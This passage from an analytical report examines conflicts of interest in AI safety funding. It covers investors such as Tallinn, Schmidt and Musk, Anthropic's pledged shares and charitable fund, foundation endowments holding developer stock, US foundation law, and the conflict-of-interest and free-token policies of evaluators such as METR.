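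One of the first grantees was Zico Kolter, head of Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department. His project is on why an attack developed for one AI model often works on others, according to the university's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program*. Kolter had joined OpenAI's board the previous summer and chaired its safety committee, so an OpenAI director was studying the weaknesses of AI models with money from an Anthropic investor. There is little reason to distrust his findings, because the topic is technical and other researchers can try to reproduce the results. The example mainly shows how hard it would be to fund leading researchers in this field and avoid every tie to a developer.

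Schmidt Sciences has also joined the AI Alignment Project, an international research effort led by the British government's AI Security Institute. Schmidt Sciences lists Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the other participants. The institute is therefore working with Anthropic, whose models it tests before release, and with Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit founded by an early Anthropic investor. Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences have both given to the developers' own AI Safety Fund, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

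Most of this work is basic research by academics. The grants to METR and Epoch AI matter more for evaluation. METR lists Schmidt Sciences as a supporter, and Epoch AI received money in December 2025 to pilot a benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems. Neither group states how much it received.

### Elon Musk

Elon Musk was one of the first wealthy donors to fund AI safety research. In January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn had co-founded the year before. That July the institute announced about $7 million in grants, funded by Musk and Open Philanthropy, to 37 research teams chosen from about 300 applicants. Musk also gave money to the Future of Humanity Institute, as Fortune noted, and to OpenAI.

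Musk founded his own developer, xAI, in March 2023. Later that month he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asking every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He may well have been sincere, since he had been warning about AI for almost a decade. But a pause would have held back OpenAI and Google while xAI hired its first staff, and few readers of the letter knew that xAI existed. Tallinn also signed, but he had less to gain because the pause would have applied to Anthropic, which had released Claude that month.

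Musk's old donations to the Future of Life Institute do not seem to have helped xAI in the institute's *AI Safety Index*, for which a panel of outside experts grades developers. In July 2025 the index gave xAI a D. The highest grade, a C+, went to Anthropic, in which Tallinn, the institute's co-founder, had invested. Anthropic may have deserved it, and the panel rather than Tallinn did the grading, but a lower-ranked developer could fairly have raised the connection.

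Unlike the other investors, Musk made his best-known safety grants eight years before he founded xAI, when most of the groups that now test frontier models did not exist. xAI is now linked to evaluators as a client, since Epoch AI lists model evaluations for xAI among its work in 2025.

### Tracing METR's supporters

METR has the strictest funding rules of the evaluators, so its list of supporters is a good test of how widely these investors' money is spread. Two of the listed supporters are directly connected to Anthropic's first funding round.

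SFF is more closely tied to its donor than Schmidt Sciences is. Tallinn's money reached METR through one intermediary, SFF, over which he has a lot of control. He supplied all the money in the rounds that recommended grants to METR in 2024 and 2025, and he could change the amounts. Schmidt Sciences is also one step away from an early investor, but it is an institution with its own staff, so Schmidt may be less involved in individual grants.

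Any link between Tallinn and METR through Longview Philanthropy is less direct. Longview runs pooled funds that support METR, and SFF recommended $522,000 for Longview's general support in 2024. There is no sign that any of that money went to METR. Even if some did, Longview would have made that decision.

METR also thanks unnamed "individuals from Jane Street". Jane Street and one of its employees, Craig Falls, were among the buyers of FTX's Anthropic shares. They were not early investors. The donors may be other employees who own no Anthropic shares, but any who share in the firm's profits could still gain from its stake.

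METR's remaining supporters include large American foundations, the British government's AI Security Institute, and technology founders such as Dylan Field of Figma. Some of them could own shares in an AI developer, directly or through investment funds, as many wealthy people and institutions do, so METR's list of supporters does not rule out funding from investors in AI developers. But METR has so many other funders that no single investor in Anthropic is likely to be essential to it.

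### How the three compare

| Donor | Interest in developers | Who chooses the grants | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn | Probably about 1% of Anthropic | Recommenders he helps pick; he can change the amounts | The investment and many grants, but not the size of his stake |
| Schmidt | Invested in Anthropic and Mistral; fortune from Google | Schmidt Sciences, often after open calls | The investments and many grantees, but not the size of his stakes |
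| Musk | Founded and controls xAI | The Future of Life Institute, for the 2015 grants | His ownership and the 2015 gift |

Musk has by far the strongest interest in a developer, but he matters least to evaluators today because he is not one of their main donors. Tallinn matters most because his Anthropic shares are probably worth more than the stake Moskovitz and Tuna gave away, he still owns them personally, and he has the final say over grants to groups that test Anthropic's models.

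Tallinn has also been the most open of the three. *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* sets out his giving policies and a commitment for 2020 to 2024, and he published an overview of his donations for each of those years. He discusses his investment with critics under his own name. Schmidt's investments and grants are also public, but readers have to piece them together from separate sources.

Tallinn's disclosures have the same problem to a lesser degree. SFF's announcements list his name beside every grant, including those to METR, Apollo Research and the Alignment Research Center, but omit his stake in Anthropic, whose models these groups have tested or may test. SFF could easily add a line about his shares and their approximate value, so that outsiders would not have to work this out from Estonian newspapers.

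## Donations from developers' founders, staff and charitable funds

Jaan Tallinn probably owns about 1% of Anthropic. The company's seven co-founders together own roughly 9% and have pledged to give most of it to charity. About half of the employees have also pledged shares, and in October 2026 Anthropic set aside stock for its own charitable fund. Anthropic says these promises cover roughly 20% of the company.

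At the price investors paid in the November listing, the promised Anthropic stock was worth about $250 billion. Most of that money will probably go to causes other than AI safety, but 1% of it would be more than the roughly $1.9 billion that Manifund expects AI safety funders to give in 2026.

The table shows the value of the main sources at the offer price of $83 a share. The figures come from *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), which used a TechCrunch estimate for the staff donations.

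| Source | Value | Rough share of the company | When most of it can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledges | $112 billion | 8% | By November 2027 |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | 5% | No timetable |
| Staff pledges and Anthropic's match | $66 billion | 5% | By May 2027 |

### The co-founders' pledges

Anthropic's co-founders pledged 80% of their shares when they started the company, according to a company announcement quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026). They were interested in charity long before they were rich. According to Pollard, Jared Kaplan recalls that, as doctoral students, he and Dario Amodei discussed which causes did the most good. Amodei and another co-founder, Jack Clark, have also publicly promised to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities.

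The founders' 80% pledges are not binding, and a founder who changed her mind would face only embarrassment. In its stock market filing, Anthropic described the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and left the amounts, timing and recipients open. The company's lawyers would probably have wanted that wording whatever the founders intended, since investors might otherwise complain if the donations never came.

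Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have managed to give away everything they promised. David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give little at first because they are busy. He still expects Anthropic's donors to eventually give what they promised, because they will have more money than they could sensibly use or leave to their children.

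Even a founder who keeps the pledge in full will care about the share price, because at the offer price the average founder would still have about $4 billion of stock after giving away about $16 billion.

The founders now have less reason to delay giving away shares. In 2024 Karnofsky pointed to voting rights when readers asked whether his wife might sell some of her shares. Those rights matter less now because the founders' 50.1% of the general vote comes from one special share with no claim on profits, so they could give away a great deal of ordinary stock and still control that vote. However, the terms of the listing stop them from selling or donating most of their shares for up to a year. Some of the shares may become available around May 2027.

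### How Anthropic matches staff donations

Anthropic matches employees' share donations with its own stock. It adds three shares for every share donated by longer-serving employees and one for every share donated by newer employees, so the company seems to have made the offer less generous as it grew.

Tax law makes donating shares more attractive. A donor who gives away shares that have risen in value can deduct their full market value from her income and never pays tax on the gain, as UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire* explains. If an early employee sold $1 million of shares that cost her almost nothing, she would owe tax on nearly the whole amount before donating the rest. If she donates the shares directly, charity gets the full $1 million, and a three-to-one match brings the total to $4 million. Several members of Congress have objected to the lost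 tax revenue.

TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion of stock, at $95 a share, and that Anthropic would add about $53 billion. If Anthropic matches every pledge at either three to one or one to one, about $15 billion of the pledged stock must qualify for the higher rate. A fairly small group of early employees will therefore direct much of the money, and they probably also have the closest ties to effective altruism and the AI safety groups around it.

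Anthropic funds the match by issuing new shares instead of spending cash, which slightly reduces its other shareholders' stakes. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, drew attention to the large non-cash expense that results. Anthropic's October filing put the expense at $541 million for 2025, about 4% of its operating expenses, according to Token Runner (which discloses that it is built with Claude). The listing price was several times what Anthropic's shares were worth in 2025, so any of those matching shares that charities still hold are now worth much more than the expense Anthropic recorded for them.

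Many employees will give through donor-advised funds. Anthropic works with providers of these accounts, including Daffy. An employee who puts shares into an account can wait as long as she likes before recommending a recipient, because donor-advised funds have no annual minimum payout. Private foundations, by contrast, generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year. Daffy's chief executive, Adam Nash, expects people who work in AI to give quickly because they can see how fast the technology is changing. He may be right, but his company has a commercial interest in attracting these donors.

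Most Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. Some already have cash to donate, because the company let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of stock in February 2026.

The match also makes it harder to separate a company's money from its employees' money. An evaluator might refuse grants from developers but accept personal gifts from their staff. If an early Anthropic employee gave that evaluator $100,000 of shares and the match went there too, the evaluator would receive $400,000, including $300,000 from Anthropic. A rule on staff donations therefore needs to cover matching as well.

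### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced its own charitable fund in *Investing in the public benefit*, published on 18 October 2026. In the filing eight days later, it reported contributing 846,840,960 shares to the fund, or 5% of the company as of June. The announcement had said the contribution required shareholders' approval. The filing did not mention a vote, according to Token Runner, though one could have taken place between the two dates.

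So far the shares are closer to a reserve than a donation. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic has in effect issued shares to itself. For accounting purposes, the shares do not count as outstanding while the fund holds them. Charities will gain nothing, and other shareholders will lose nothing, until the fund sells the shares or gives them away. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, holds its stake as a separate nonprofit.

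Anthropic's board will decide who gets the money until it approves a separate system for governing the fund. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect four of the seven directors, so the founders may not always get their way. But the directors are responsible for running Anthropic, so a grant from this fund would be a grant from the developer. Anthropic has promised to publish more about the fund's governance in the coming months. It chose a limited liability company over a charity so that it could switch between forms of giving. One drawback is that such a company, unlike a charity, generally does not have to publish a tax return listing its grants.

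The fund could become much larger, because the board may add up to another 2% of the company each time the share price rises 50% above the last milestone, starting from the offer price. The first milestone is $124.50 a share, and the price must close above it on at least 90 of 120 trading days. At that price, another 2% of the company would be worth about $45 billion. Anthropic's shares closed at $87.64 on 23 November, so they would have to rise by about 42% to reach the first milestone.

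This money may never reach evaluators. Anthropic's main example of what the fund might address was AI's effect on jobs, and it also mentioned large donations to traditional nonprofits or payments to particular groups of people. Anthropic keeps its AI safety research inside the company because, it says, the work has both public and commercial value. It also promised not to use the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political donations.

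### Amodei's votes on charities' shares

Two charities that own Anthropic shares have given Dario Amodei the right to vote them. The agreements are among the exhibits to the October filing, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Each is an irrevocable proxy, which means the charity cannot take its votes back. The charities still own the shares and benefit if the price rises.

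These votes will rarely change a result now because, as Zinner explains, the founders' special share outvotes all the ordinary shares combined. The proxies mattered more before the listing, when the founders did not yet have that share. They could matter again if the seven founders disagreed, because the founders hold the special share jointly, while Amodei alone holds the proxies.

Companies have an ordinary reason to want such a proxy. When shareholders give stock to charity, the votes may be spread among organisations that know little about the company's business, and a proxy keeps them with someone who knows it. Anthropic's matching shares avoid this problem because they are Class N stock, which has the same claim on profits as ordinary stock but no general vote. Either way, a charity can gain a large financial interest in Anthropic without any say in how the company is run.

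Amodei's proxy over the two charities' shares weakens outside scrutiny, because a charity with ordinary voting shares could vote against a director or support a shareholder proposal for an independent safety audit. The two charities can still sell their shares or criticise Anthropic in public, but they cannot vote against Amodei's wishes. The effect on evaluators would depend on the kind of charity. A provider of donor-advised funds mostly follows its account holders' advice about grants, whereas a foundation that chose its own grantees might be paying for the evaluation of a company whose chief executive voted the foundation's shares. The proxy would not give Amodei control over the grants in either case.

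### Donors to Anthropic's reviewers

Karnofsky led the work on the new version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic published in February 2026. The policy recommends that major developers have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires that these reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. On the forum LessWrong, Karnofsky pointed out the complication that many Anthropic employees belong socially to the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might do the reviews.

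The policy's requirement may not solve this problem. Taking cash from an Anthropic employee does not give a nonprofit a stake in Anthropic, so the nonprofit would probably still qualify as a reviewer even if such gifts paid for most of its budget. It would have a clearer financial interest if it kept donated shares. METR avoids the issue by refusing money from AI companies and their executives, but not every evaluator refuses such money.

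Karnofsky deserves credit for raising this publicly, since his own household could be one of the largest donors. If the founders have similar holdings, his wife's pledge was worth about $16 billion at the offer price, more than 200 times the $71 million in commitments that METR reported in August.

One fear is that donors from Anthropic will support groups that make the company look responsible and neglect groups that want to stop it. A commenter on the EA Forum predicted that people in the industry would be reluctant to "bite the hand that feeds them". Transformer expected these donors to fund evaluators, alignment researchers and moderate policy groups well. It expected them to give little to MIRI, to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, or to groups that want less regulation.

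This could happen without anyone asking an evaluator to change a finding. Suppose one evaluator concludes that Anthropic can manage the risks of its models with better monitoring, and another concludes that it should stop training them. If donors find the first more sensible and fund it, it can hire more staff and publish more reports. After a few years, most of the evidence may come from people who hold that view, which would skew the overall picture even if every report were honest.

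Self-interest is hard to separate from conviction in these donations. Karnofsky has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing developers down. Someone who agreed with him would rather fund an evaluator than a campaign for a pause, even if she owned no Anthropic shares. Many employees presumably joined Anthropic because they already held such views, and many evaluators share them.

Defenders of these donations point out that the donors are varied. An estimated 2,600 of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees take part in its donation programme. Some care most about malaria or animal welfare, and others took the job because they were frightened of AI. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, told Transformer that he would be "very enthusiastic" about employees using their money to improve their own industry, since they understand it better than almost anyone. He also warned that paying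 people to hold you accountable is always risky.

A variety of donors gives less protection against a bias that most of them share, and many of them work together and read the same arguments.

An Anthropic employee who has put shares in a donor-advised fund no longer owns them and gains nothing personally if they rise in value, which is a real safeguard. But she still recommends where the money goes, and she may own other Anthropic shares and hope for a promotion, so she may still think of Anthropic when choosing grantees. The founders' pledged shares remain their own property until they give them away.

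### Where the money has gone so far

Most of Anthropic's known corporate gifts have had little to do with evaluation. Canelakes lists $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco area, of which the first $500,000 went to a food bank, an interfaith winter shelter and two other charities. Anthropic has also committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on work, and $150 million to a fellowship that helps nonprofits use AI. The fellowship may do a lot of good, but it could also bring Anthropic new customers.

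Anthropic has been more willing to spend on AI policy. It gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which advocates AI safeguards and supports political candidates who favour them. According to Transformer, Anthropic employees had given $401,250 by March to the campaigns of four politicians, two of whom Public First Action also supported. These donations show that the company and its staff will give money to support some AI regulation. They are weak evidence that staff would fund Anthropic's opponents, because they overlap with causes the company supports.

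Much less is public about the employees' charitable donations. The $541 million matching expense suggests that staff committed at least $180 million of their own stock in 2025, if Anthropic never matched at more than three to one and recorded the shares at their value at the time. Some of that may have reached AI safety groups. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one co-founder plans to donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings scheme for children. Pollard also spoke to the head of the Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on wild animal welfare. The head had been in contact with a couple of Anthropic employees and expected substantial new support for animal causes.

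Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. The refusal is sometimes taken as early evidence of bias, but Coefficient Giving could have had many other reasons for it, and its money has come mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna rather than Anthropic's staff. Tallinn is a better comparison, because he owns Anthropic shares and has still funded MIRI, which shows that a shareholder can fund the company's opponents. Unlike staff donors, though, he has no manager at Anthropic whose reaction he might worry about.

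Better evidence should come after spring 2027, when most employees can finally give away their shares, though donor-advised funds may hide some of it.

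## Foundation endowments invested in the companies their grantees examine

Donors often give a foundation shares instead of cash, and those shares can stay in its endowment for years. The foundation may then own part of a company while paying for research that could hurt that company. Critics attacked such conflicts long before anyone evaluated AI models, most famously those at the Gates Foundation.

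### The Gates Foundation's investments

The Los Angeles Times published a two-part investigation of the Gates Foundation's endowment in January 2007. *Dark cloud over good works of Gates Foundation* (Piller, Sanders and Dixon, 2007) described a 14-month-old boy in Ebocha, Nigeria, who had received polio and measles vaccines through a campaign the foundation supported. He had struggled to breathe for most of his life, and people there blamed fumes from a nearby oil plant. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Gates Foundation Investments Often Don’t Jibe With Philanthropic Priorities* (2007), the foundation had invested in Eni, Shell, Exxon Mobil and other companies responsible for gas flares in the Niger Delta.

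The second article, the Los Angeles Times' *Money clashes with mission*, included a closer parallel to AI evaluation. Solid Ground, a Seattle nonprofit that counsels victims of predatory lenders, had received $1.2 million from the foundation since 1998. The foundation also held more than $2 million in securities from Ameriquest, a mortgage lender whose parent company had agreed to pay $295 million to settle borrowers' claims, without admitting wrongdoing. One of Solid Ground's employees had lost her home after borrowing from Ameriquest and was suing it.

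According to IRE (2007), an association of investigative reporters, the newspaper calculated that about 41% of the foundation's investments, excluding government bonds and securities on loan, were in companies that worked against its goals or philosophy. That share depends on which companies are counted as doing so. The newspaper included only companies that rating services ranked among the worst, but some of its examples, such as casinos and brewers, had little to do with any particular grant.

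The Gates Foundation at first promised a review, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Gates Foundation Reviews Investments* (2007), but it soon made clear that it expected no change. In *Our Investments* (2007), the foundation argued that it had no expertise in ranking companies and that any ranking would be full of arbitrary choices, such as whether to fail a company if 1% of its output went into cigarette packaging. It also thought that companies would often not notice if it sold its small stakes. Its chief executive, Patty Stonesifer, called it "naive" to think that stockholders could change corporate practices, according to *Questions for Gates Foundation, Nigeria Funds* (2007).

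These are decent arguments against trying to reform hundreds of companies by selling their shares, but they are much weaker for a foundation that pays evaluators. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so the foundation doesn't need a rating service to find out whether it owns shares in one that its grantee tests. The purpose of selling would be to make the foundation a more trustworthy funder, and selling would do that even if the developer never noticed.

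The foundation made two exceptions. It would not invest in companies, such as tobacco makers, whose profits depended on conduct it found egregious, or hold shares that would create a conflict of interest for Bill or Melinda Gates. The second exception protected the founders' impartiality but not that of a grantee like Solid Ground.

Solid Ground was probably in little danger, though. The Ameriquest securities made up less than 0.01% of a $35 billion endowment, and no sensible foundation would drop a grantee to protect them. People objected to the investment because the foundation was profiting from harm, which is true of a holding of any size, but a foundation would need a much larger stake to have a financial motive to go easy on a company.

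A foundation can also acquire a conflict of interest through a gift. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Gates Foundation Under Fire for Owning Berkshire Stock* (2007) reported that the newspaper had raised questions in May 2007 about Berkshire Hathaway shares that Warren Buffett had donated to the Gates Foundation. Berkshire had invested in PetroChina, whose state-owned parent drilled for oil in Sudan, where the foundation did charitable work.

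### What US law requires

American law has special rules for private foundations, which usually get their money from one person, family or company. Congress created most of these rules in 1969 and enforces them with penalty taxes. The four rules that look as if they might prevent this kind of conflict do not prevent it.

| Rule | What a private foundation must do | Why the conflict remains |
|---|---|---|
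| Payout | Spend about 5% of the value of its investments each year on grants and other charitable work | The foundation still chooses its grantees and its investments |
| Self-dealing | Avoid almost all sales, loans and similar deals with its major donors, its managers, their close families and companies they control | An independent evaluator is not one of these insiders |
| Business holdings | Keep the combined stake of the foundation and its insiders to 20% of a company's votes, or 35% if outsiders control the company | A much smaller stake can dominate an endowment |
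| Risky investments | Invest with ordinary care, so that losses do not endanger its charitable work | The concern is losses rather than bias, and shares received as gifts are exempt |

The self-dealing rule would stop a donor from selling his Anthropic shares to his own foundation, even below market price. He could still donate the shares, and the foundation could keep them while paying an evaluator to test Claude.

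The limit on business holdings is just as easy to satisfy. A foundation may own up to 2% of a company regardless of what its insiders own. At Anthropic's listing valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% is $30 billion, nearly twice what the average co-founder has pledged to charity.

Public disclosure is a more useful safeguard, and the Los Angeles Times relied on the investments listed in the Gates Foundation's tax returns. The law also leaves a foundation free to avoid the conflict. The Internal Revenue Service confirmed in 2015 that managers who invest prudently can consider the foundation's charitable purposes and need not always seek the highest return.

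### The OpenAI Foundation

Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, so it has no minimum payout, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) explains. It is also exempt from the limit on private foundations' business holdings. It owns 26% of OpenAI, and a private foundation would probably have had to sell part of that stake.

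The OpenAI Foundation valued its OpenAI shares at about $140.2 billion and its rights to more shares at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, in a tax filing that the New York Times obtained, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, whereas a 5% payout on $167 billion would be more than $8 billion. It then approved $1 billion of grants in about eight months of 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

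The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to health and AI resilience. On its website, it describes the resilience programme as support for technical work that increases AI's benefits and reduces its risks, a description broad enough to include testing models. An evaluator that used one of these grants to test OpenAI's models would depend on a funder whose wealth is almost entirely OpenAI stock.

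In January 2026 the foundation and the company shared all but one board member, so nearly the same people oversaw the company and the grants. Orson Aguilar, a leader of a coalition of nonprofits that monitors them, asked whether the foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, sees the close connection as an advantage because the foundation will have more to give if OpenAI succeeds. He is right about the money, but it also gives the foundation a reason to dislike bad news about OpenAI.

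Groups considering applying to it for a grant will have noticed its mixed record with critics. It gave $450,000 to PICO California, a member of Aguilar's coalition, with no special limits on advocacy, and PICO planned to keep pressing it for more grants. But OpenAI had also subpoenaed several nonprofits, including members of the coalition, in its lawsuit with Elon Musk.

### Smaller stakes in Anthropic

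Anthropic has had nonprofit investors almost from the start. Anthropic (2021) named the Center for Emerging Risk Research, later Polaris Ventures, among the backers of its first large funding round, and the company named it again in the round that Sam Bankman-Fried led a year later. The announcements did not give the size of its investments. If Polaris kept its first-round shares, they have grown about 250-fold in value, as Jaan Tallinn's have, and even a modest purchase could now make up most of a small nonprofit's endowment.

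The Ford Foundation later bought a small stake in Anthropic, paying $5 million for shares from the FTX estate in 2024, according to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat at the AI*. The Omidyar Network ($1.5 million) and the Nathan Cummings Foundation ($1 million) bought shares alongside it. ImpactAlpha disclosed that Ford is one of its investors. The three buyers got no special rights but hoped to consult regularly with Anthropic, above all about giving workers a say in how their employers use AI. They acknowledged that their reputations might make the company look more responsible than it was, and each said it would sell if Anthropic failed to live up to its values.

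Roy Swan, who runs Ford's mission investments, said investors like Ford bring an "objective viewpoint". Ford may well be more objective than a venture capital firm, but owning shares makes it less objective than it would otherwise be.

By June 2026 the three stakes had grown more than 30-fold, according to ImpactAlpha's *SpaceX, Anthropic IPOs set to unlock billions in liquidity for impact LPs*, which would make Ford's worth at least $150 million. Even twice that would be less than 2% of the $18.6 billion in total assets shown in the Ford Foundation's *Financial Statements and Report of Independent Certified Public Accountants* (2026). Ford approved $773 million of grants in 2025 and could lose the whole stake without cutting its grantmaking much. The Nathan Cummings Foundation paid a fifth as much as Ford for its stake but is far more exposed, because its shares could bring in at least three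 times what it gives away in a year.

A foundation can become an investor in an AI developer by accident. The Skoll Foundation is due a windfall from SpaceX, which attracted charitable investors with its plans for satellite internet. In February 2026, Musk merged SpaceX with xAI, his AI company. Skoll is also among the backers of the Audacious Project, which funded METR. The link between Skoll's investment and METR's work is very weak, since the Audacious Project has many donors and METR's first Frontier Risk Report did not cover xAI. But a careful foundation would need to check its investments regularly, because a company it invested in for other reasons may start building frontier AI.

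### Where the incentive lies

An example with invented numbers helps to show who has a reason to protect a developer. Suppose a foundation has a $10 billion endowment, with half of it in one developer's shares, and pays out 5% a year, or $500 million. If the shares fall by 20%, the endowment loses $1 billion and yearly grants drop to $450 million. (Good Ventures would look much like this if Bass (2026) were right about its Anthropic shares, which is unconfirmed.)

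Suppose an evaluator gets a tenth of its budget from this foundation. If the foundation cuts all its grants equally, each shrinks by 10%, and the evaluator loses 1% of its budget. If the foundation stops funding the evaluator, the evaluator loses 10%.

The evaluator therefore has little reason of its own to worry about the share price, and much more reason to worry about annoying the foundation. If it published a report that made the developer lose a fifth of its value, the fall itself would reduce the evaluator's budget by only 1%. The same is true of an evaluator that gets 90% of its budget from the foundation. The same percentage cut to its grant would reduce its budget by 9%, while losing the grant would reduce it by 90%.

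The foundation has far more money at stake in the share price than in the grant. If the evaluator's budget is $50 million, the foundation gives it $5 million a year, while the fall in the share price costs the foundation $1 billion. Withdrawing the grant afterwards would not recover that loss. A foundation that wanted to protect its shares would do better to choose lenient evaluators in the first place, which outsiders would find much harder to spot than a cancelled grant.

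The share price matters more to an evaluator if its donors all own the same stock, a danger Stan also raised. If every donor had half its endowment in the developer's stock and cut its grants equally, the evaluator would lose 10% of its budget, as much as if one of ten donors giving equal amounts had left.

The conflict also depends on how much of the endowment is invested in the developer. A 20% fall in OpenAI's value would cost the OpenAI Foundation about $33 billion, more than it has pledged to health and AI resilience. If Ford's Anthropic shares are worth $300 million, the same fall in Anthropic's value would cost Ford $60 million, or about $3 million a year in grants.

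### Selling, blind trusts and separate managers

Selling the developer's shares does the most to remove the conflict, because the foundation then no longer loses money when an evaluator reports bad news. A private foundation would owe little tax on the sale, since the federal rate on its investment gains is about 1.4%. The larger cost is the growth it gives up. If Ford had sold its Anthropic shares after they doubled, it would have missed most of the gain.

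Timing a sale can also be a problem, even after any restrictions on selling newly listed shares expire. A foundation that funds evaluators may hear about their findings early, and selling a listed developer's shares just before a damaging report would look terrible and could be illegal. The foundation could avoid this by committing in advance to sell a fixed number of shares each month.

Aguilar's coalition wants the OpenAI Foundation to diversify in case AI valuations collapse, which would also reduce its conflict of interest. The foundation appoints the company's directors through special governance rights, so it could probably sell much of its stake without giving up control. But it could not sell $140 billion of shares quickly, and it would still be an awkward funder for anyone testing OpenAI's models as long as it controls the company.

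Politicians often use blind trusts, in which a trustee manages the assets without telling the owner what they are. A blind trust works badly for a foundation with a large stake in one developer, because the foundation knows what it put in. It stops knowing what it owns only once the trustee has sold the shares, which the foundation could do itself. A blind trust would also hide the endowment's investments from the public, making an investigation like the one in 2007 much harder.

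Separate investment managers are easier to arrange. The Gates Foundation kept a strict firewall between the people who invested its endowment and those who made its grants, and in 2006 it moved the endowment into a separate entity. Such a firewall is valuable for a funder of evaluators because an investment manager worried about a developer's share price cannot pressure the grantmakers, who may not even know how many of the developer's shares the foundation owns. But the firewall applied only to staff, and Bill and Melinda Gates oversaw both sides. It also did not help the people in Ebocha, because it kept the investors from considering what the grants were for.

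The OpenAI Foundation would need a board separate from the company's. California required something like this in the 1990s, when nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies and their charitable assets went to new foundations with their own boards. Critics of OpenAI's arrangement say the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls the Danish drug maker, also has a fully independent board. An independent board could still worry about the value of the foundation's shares, but its members would not also be responsible for the company's success.

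## What evaluators accept, refuse and disclose

An evaluator can choose whose money to take and how much to publish about it, though it cannot control what its donors own. METR refuses payment from developers, whereas Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says developers should pay a fair price for evaluations. Epoch AI relies mainly on grants but also does contract work for developers. The table compares the rules on the three groups' websites.

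| | METR | Apollo Research | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money from developers | Refuses it | Charges market rates; refuses other grants and investments from organisations it evaluates | Accepts contracts |
| Gifts from developers' staff | Refuses them | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Free use of models | Accepts it, including for its own research | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| List of donors | Many names, no amounts | Not included | Names and most amounts, from $70,000 up |
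| Conflict-of-interest policy | Published in full | Published in part | Criteria for choosing clients |

"Not mentioned" means that the group's page on funding or conflicts has no rule on the subject. The group may still have one internally.

### METR's ban on gifts from developers' staff

METR was once open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. That limit was loose, because an evaluator that got 40% of its income from the staff of companies it tested would struggle to convince people of its independence.

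By March 2026 METR had a narrower rule. It told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it worked with directly on major decisions about risk, and that in practice it was usually much stricter. The stated rule would still have allowed an ordinary Anthropic engineer to donate.

METR now turns down any donation "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". It probably adopted this ban after March, since it would otherwise have mentioned it to Transformer. The donation page that states the ban also describes METR's Frontier Risk Report, which came out in May. The page gives no reason for the ban. The most likely reason is the amount of money employees could soon donate, because Anthropic had let its staff sell shares in February and was preparing to list on the stock market. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer,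 already had a similar rule.

The phrase "at the direction of" extends the ban to grants that employees recommend from donor-advised funds. A ban on gifts made "by" employees might not cover those grants, since the employees no longer own the money. METR may still find the rule hard to enforce, because gifts through every.org arrive in batches and METR has to rely partly on donors reading the notice.

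The ban also depends entirely on where a donor currently works. As worded, it would allow a gift from a former Anthropic engineer with $50 million of shares but forbid one from a new employee with no shares.

METR can be strict because it has plenty of other donors. Poorer groups may find donations from developers' employees harder to refuse. In March, Transformer found that the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published conflict policy on such donations. The lack of a policy matters less for MIRI, which openly opposes what the developers are trying to build, than for groups that want people to trust their tests.

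### Free tokens

Developers charge for using their models by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. METR gets a lot of tokens free. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given it access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. The arrangement is long-standing, and METR mentioned "compute credits" from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies in an earlier statement about its role.

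Gyges thinks the tokens undermine METR's refusal of cash, because tokens are these companies' main product. He is sure METR would never resell them but estimates they would fetch many millions of dollars.

How much this matters depends on what METR does with the tokens. METR has to run a model to test it, so free tokens for an evaluation are hardly a gift. Free tokens for METR's own research are closer to a donation, because METR would otherwise have to buy them or do less research. Several companies have let METR use their models for research even when it was not evaluating anything for them. Providing these tokens probably costs a developer much less than the list price, but METR's dependence is better measured by what it would have to pay to replace them.

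METR calls the free tokens it gets from developers "significant" on its website but doesn't give their value. It could publish a yearly figure for each company at list prices. If the total were $1 million, METR could easily pay for the tokens itself, and critics would have little left to object to. If it were $20 million, METR would be relying on developers for a large part of its budget.

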